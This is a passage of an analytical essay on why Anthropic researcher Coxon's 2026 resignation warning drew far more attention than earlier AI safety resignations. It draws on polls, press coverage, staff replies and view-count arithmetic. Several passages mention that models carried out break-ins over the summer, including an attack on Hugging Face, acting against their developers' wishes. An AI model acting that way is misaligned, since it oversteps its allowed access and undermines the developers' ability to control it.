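Sharma's letter got a very different reception, as the PC Gamer headline *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* suggests. The article mentioned the implication that Anthropic might be straying from its principles to compete, but gave more space to the letter's footnotes and closing poem. It also quoted an X user who saw the letter as one more of a familiar kind, joking that the AI safety resignation letter had become "a distinct literary genre". The user's earlier examples were Leike, Kokotajlo, Sutskever, Schulman and Christiano, who had all left OpenAI.

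After Coxon left, The Next Web wrote that the episode exposed "not hypocrisy but a trap", because everyone involved seemed to believe in the danger and nobody thought they could stop alone. The outlet had already criticized Anthropic in June, when it published a timeline of the gap between the company's warnings and its conduct. Its verdict fits the experiments in which people largely forgave hypocrites who admitted what they were doing.

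Newport was angrier because of the admissions. In his view, Anthropic's staff had said they were building something like a weapon of mass destruction and had no interest in stopping, and "now they're bragging about it". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, called for a boycott of both Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products, and Newport approved. So even people who were furious at what Anthropic's employees had said did not conclude that it was the worse company.

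Ian Krietzberg, a correspondent at Puck News, said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on OpenAI or Anthropic and that his complaint was "broad ideas-based, not specific company wrongdoing", according to Forlini. The campaign group Public Citizen was more sympathetic, but its *Concerns over AI Corporations’ Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch* treated his exit as one in a series from leading AI companies. Most of these reactions were about the industry, which is unsurprising given what Coxon said.

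### What had changed since February?

The public became more hostile to AI between the two Anthropic departures, partly because of data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which AI runs. Lichtenberg reports that in three separate trackers, opinion shifted from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. Sharma resigned during this shift. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said it was not a good thing to build data centres rapidly, and 77% were worried about higher electricity rates. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one from each main party, had moved to pause or restrict construction.

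People who are angry about their electricity bills are probably readier to listen to someone who says AI companies are reckless, and to pass the message on, even if they don't believe that AI could kill everyone. This would have helped someone who left OpenAI just as much.

The summer's break-ins gave people a concrete example of models acting against their developers' wishes. Forlini thought they were one reason Coxon's warning spread further than earlier ones, along with worries about data centres and jobs. But the break-ins cannot be the whole explanation, because the July letter on pacing AI also came after the Hugging Face attack and drew much less attention, despite having more than 1,100 signatories. OpenAI's models carried out the best-known attack, so the example would have supported a warning from someone leaving OpenAI even better.

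Coxon's message was also easier to repeat. His first post accused two famous companies of "gambling with our lives", while Sharma wrote about a series of interconnected crises and the limits of wisdom. Leike had been clear too, but he complained mostly about one company's priorities, which matter less to people outside it. Critics were right that Coxon's posts gave little evidence, but that seems to have done little to stop them from spreading. It may even have helped, since people could follow the posts without understanding how Anthropic worked.

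His posts also had better early publicity. paddo says the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive 18 minutes before they appeared, and three AI policy accounts shared them within 15 minutes. This looks like an ordinary press embargo, where a newspaper gets a story early and agrees when to publish. It would explain why the posts spread quickly at first, but many stories get little attention even with an embargo and friendly accounts sharing them.

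### Agreement from people who still worked there

Three Anthropic researchers publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct about what people at the company believed. Samuel Marks added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as Nolan reported, and Joe Benton called the account "broadly accurate". Based on the timestamps in X post IDs, Hubinger replied about 83 minutes after Coxon's first post and Marks about six hours after, so most people who saw the original could also have seen both replies.

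paddo thought these replies were the reason the posts went viral, and contrasted them with "silence from the building" after earlier resignations. That is a little unfair to 2024, when Altman did not dispute Leike's criticism and insiders backed up his complaint about computing power. But nobody senior at OpenAI had answered Leike with a personal estimate of the chance of human extinction.

Agreement from remaining staff is a different kind of evidence from the resignation itself. Coxon was describing his colleagues' beliefs, and he might have misunderstood them, exaggerated, or known only the most worried people. Hubinger and Marks are among those colleagues, so they could say directly what they believed. They also had jobs to protect and, unlike Coxon, no resignation to justify.

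Their support confirmed that people at Anthropic were afraid, but a shared fear can be mistaken, particularly among colleagues who have read the same arguments. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within ten years was also less unusual than it sounded. Nolan pointed to a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%, and at 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best and did not support Coxon's charge that it was acting irresponsibly.

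This sort of agreement is probably more likely at a company founded on safety. Anthropic already says that AI could be catastrophic, so an employee who says the same is not contradicting the company. Its staff had also signed the July letter at about three times the rate of OpenAI's staff. To see how this affects what outsiders can learn, suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a departing employee has described colleagues' beliefs accurately.

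| | Staff speak freely | Staff are guarded |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that colleagues publicly agree if the account is accurate | 60% | 10% |
| Chance that they agree if it is not | 5% | 1% |
| Observer's belief in the account after they agree | 92% | 91% |
| Observer's belief if they say nothing | 30% | 48% |

Colleagues' agreement with a leaver's account is almost equally strong evidence at the two companies, but if the account is accurate, they are six times as likely to voice agreement where staff speak freely. Their silence counts against the account at the open company but means very little at the guarded one. So if OpenAI's staff were more guarded in 2024, the fact that few of Leike's colleagues backed him gave outsiders little reason to doubt him.

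This may be the main way Anthropic's identity helped Coxon. The company attracted people who shared his fears and let them say so, and their replies made his posts more credible and newsworthy. That is different from the public feeling let down by a company it had trusted. The effect also appeared at OpenAI, where, according to paddo, two safety staff said that week, in a personal capacity, that the companies should slow down.

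### How attention feeds on itself

The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call it an "availability cascade" when a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, so more people repeat it. In an information cascade, a related process, people accept a claim because they see that many others have, instead of relying on their own judgement. Lichtenberg, who raised both as possible explanations, noted that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore no evidence that he was more right than Sharma or Hinton.

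Zvi Mowshowitz preferred to call the episode a preference cascade, in which people admit to a view they already hold privately once they see that others will. Three researchers who say what they had long believed because a colleague has made it easier give outsiders quite a lot of evidence, while a thousand people who share a post because it is popular add almost none. Both seem to have happened in September, with the replies from staff closer to a preference cascade and most of the 169 million views closer to ordinary imitation.

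Simple arithmetic shows why view counts are such a poor measure of how strongly people reacted. Suppose a post starts with *s* viewers and every viewer brings in, on average, *r* more, where *r* is less than 1. The total number of views is then

*s / (1 − r)*

With 100,000 initial viewers, a post needs an *r* of 0.90 to reach 1 million views, about 0.98 to reach 6.1 million, and 0.9994 to reach 169 million. On these assumptions, the *r* of Coxon's post would have been only 11% higher than that of Sharma's. Real posts don't spread this simply, because X's software also affects which posts people see. But any of the differences described above, including Anthropic's reputation, could plausibly account for an 11% difference, and we can't tell from the view counts which one did.

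### Three closer comparisons

Sharma left Anthropic and Hitzig left OpenAI in the same week of February 2026, so they faced the same public mood. Sharma's exit didn't clearly overshadow Hitzig's, which suggests that leaving a safety-branded company doesn't automatically cause more alarm. Sharma's resignation got about a million views and a good deal of mockery, while Hitzig's essay in the New York Times made a detailed case that OpenAI felt it had to answer.

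This comparison is still a poor test. Hitzig objected to advertising and Sharma to the state of the world, so readers were reacting to different complaints. A newspaper essay also has no public view count to compare with that of a post on X. The comparison suggests that a good reputation does not guarantee a strong reaction, but it could not detect a moderate effect.

Coxon had left much the same job at OpenAI earlier in 2026, and hardly anyone noticed. But he left for a competitor and made no public warning, so it was not a safety resignation. If he had published the same posts when he left OpenAI, they would probably have received a lot of attention, particularly after the Hugging Face attack.

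Perhaps the most useful comparison is with Jakub Pachocki and Aidan Clark of OpenAI, who voiced their own worries about the pace of AI shortly before Coxon's posts. Both were much more senior than Coxon, and the news and the public mood were the same, yet neither caused nearly as much commotion. OpenAI had the more commercial reputation, which fits the idea that reputation mattered. But Pachocki and Clark also kept their jobs and used milder language, and a resignation makes a much better story than an expression of concern, whichever company is involved.

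An experiment could provide stronger evidence than any of these. Researchers could show people the same resignation post, randomly naming either Anthropic or OpenAI, and ask how worried it made them about the company and about AI in general. No published study seems to have done this. It would need about 1,100 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a six-point difference in the percentage who were worried. If only the 47% who had heard of Anthropic reacted to the name, it would need about 4,900 per group.

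### Did people change their minds?

People can read and share a warning without changing their minds. Polls are the best evidence of whether minds changed, though most used different questions.

| Date | Poll | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | YouGov | 43% concerned that AI will end the human race |
| November to December 2024 | YouGov | 36% concerned about the same thing |
| May to June 2026 | The Argument | 27% of registered voters think extinction from AI is likely |
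| September 2026 | Politico | 63% see at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University | 73% concerned that future AI could threaten human survival |

The questions in the last three rows became easier to agree with, so the apparent dramatic rise may not reflect a change in opinion. For example, a person can think extinction unlikely and still be concerned about it.

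The first two rows are comparable. YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults shortly after OpenAI's board had removed Altman, and MarketingProfs reported the later figure, from 1,110 adults. Leike, Kokotajlo and Brundage all left OpenAI between the two polls. Concern fell by seven points, more than chance would normally produce in samples of that size. It then rose between March and June 2025, when there was no comparable resignation. So the 2024 departures do not seem to have frightened the general public, and concern can rise without such a departure.

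YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. Much else happened in those three years, so the rise cannot be attributed to Coxon. If his posts had a large effect, it apparently did not reach conservatives, or something else offset it.

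A better test is to compare answers to the same question shortly before and after his resignation. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in late September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March despite the break-ins, the resignation and weeks of coverage. The question was not about extinction, so opinion on that could have changed separately. But 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm and only 33% about AI agents acting by themselves, so Coxon's main fear was still not the most common one.

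Support for a slowdown was strong before Coxon spoke. Common Dreams reported that 68% of the more than 1,300 likely voters polled by Data for Progress, including 63% of Republicans, supported a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. The firm published the results the day after Coxon resigned, so it must have done most or all of the interviews beforehand. A week later, the Politico poll found that 48% wanted an outright pause. Answers probably depend heavily on how a pollster describes the pause, so the lower figure is unlikely to mean that Coxon put people off the idea.

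Later polls found a similar preference for caution. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

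People may have come to care more about the risk. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that in early summer only 6% of registered voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Most of those who thought extinction likely prioritized other problems. A warning that reaches more than 100 million screens could raise that 6% without making anyone more pessimistic. Pollsters would have to ask the same question again to find out.

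None of these polls measured trust in Anthropic before and after Coxon left, so they cannot show an expectation penalty. Trust in the industry was already falling. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, trust fell from 30% to 20%. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People who trust none of these companies have little reason to be more shocked by one than another. Americans did mostly believe the warnings, though. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, noted that only 26% thought AI leaders talked about extinction as a marketing stunt.

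### What politicians and investors did

Politicians responded much faster to Coxon's departure than to earlier ones. Within about two days, Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. Lichtenberg judged that no earlier episode had produced such an immediate reaction from both American parties. The best-known congressional response to OpenAI's troubles in 2024 was a letter that five senators sent to Altman in July, two months after Leike left, asking about computing power for safety and restrictive employment agreements.

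Much of the activity in September 2026 had begun earlier. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, promised to introduce a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, but he was already working on it. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who said it was "past time for Congress to get off the sidelines", had recently introduced her own bill, according to Deutscher's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported that Senator Chris Van Hollen, also a Democrat, called for mandatory safeguards and testing the following week. By then he was responding to several warnings. Coxon seems to have given these politicians a good opportunity to push for measures they already wanted.

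The people with the most power to act were less interested. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that days before the resignation, President Trump had answered questions about AI safety by stressing the race with China, and that his administration had just won G20 support for lighter regulation.

The investor Azeem Azhar proposed a test of Anthropic's sincerity. If the company believed its technology might cause human extinction, he wrote, it should include that risk in the document it would have to publish before selling shares. Companies must warn investors about serious dangers and can be sued for omitting one, so a statement there would be harder to dismiss than a post on X. The resignation evidently did not make a share sale impossible, because Anthropic filed that document seven weeks later. It is much harder to tell how many investors the resignation put off, since Anthropic had no public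 share price. Published hiring figures also stop too early to show whether researchers became less willing to join.

### What the companies changed

In May 2024 OpenAI withdrew its non-disparagement agreements, but it also broke up the Superalignment team. On 28 May it set up a board committee on safety and security that included Altman. He left it in September, when the committee became an independent oversight body.

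The departures probably helped end the agreements, since Kokotajlo had publicly refused to sign one. The evidence that they led to the safety committee is weaker. The committee appeared less than two weeks after Leike's posts, which suggests a response, but OpenAI was about to train a new flagship model and may have been planning a committee anyway.

Four days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Amodei published his essay on slowing down, which Altman and Elon Musk endorsed. At the end of November he announced the six-week training delay. Coxon may have affected when Amodei published, or how bluntly he wrote, without being the reason he wanted to slow down. The essay began with two of Coxon's main concerns, AI that improves itself and the Hugging Face attack, but the employees who had signed the July letter shared those concerns. The day after the resignation, Nolan reported that both companies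 had already taken steps to pause training while they investigated their models' break-ins. paddo described the essay's release as coordinated, with four chief executives involved in a single news cycle, which would have been hard to arrange from scratch in four days.

OpenAI's clearest change was also the easiest to make, because Kokotajlo had objected to a contract that the company could cancel on its own. Coxon wanted an end to the race, which Anthropic could not bring about alone. At most, it could slow its own development.
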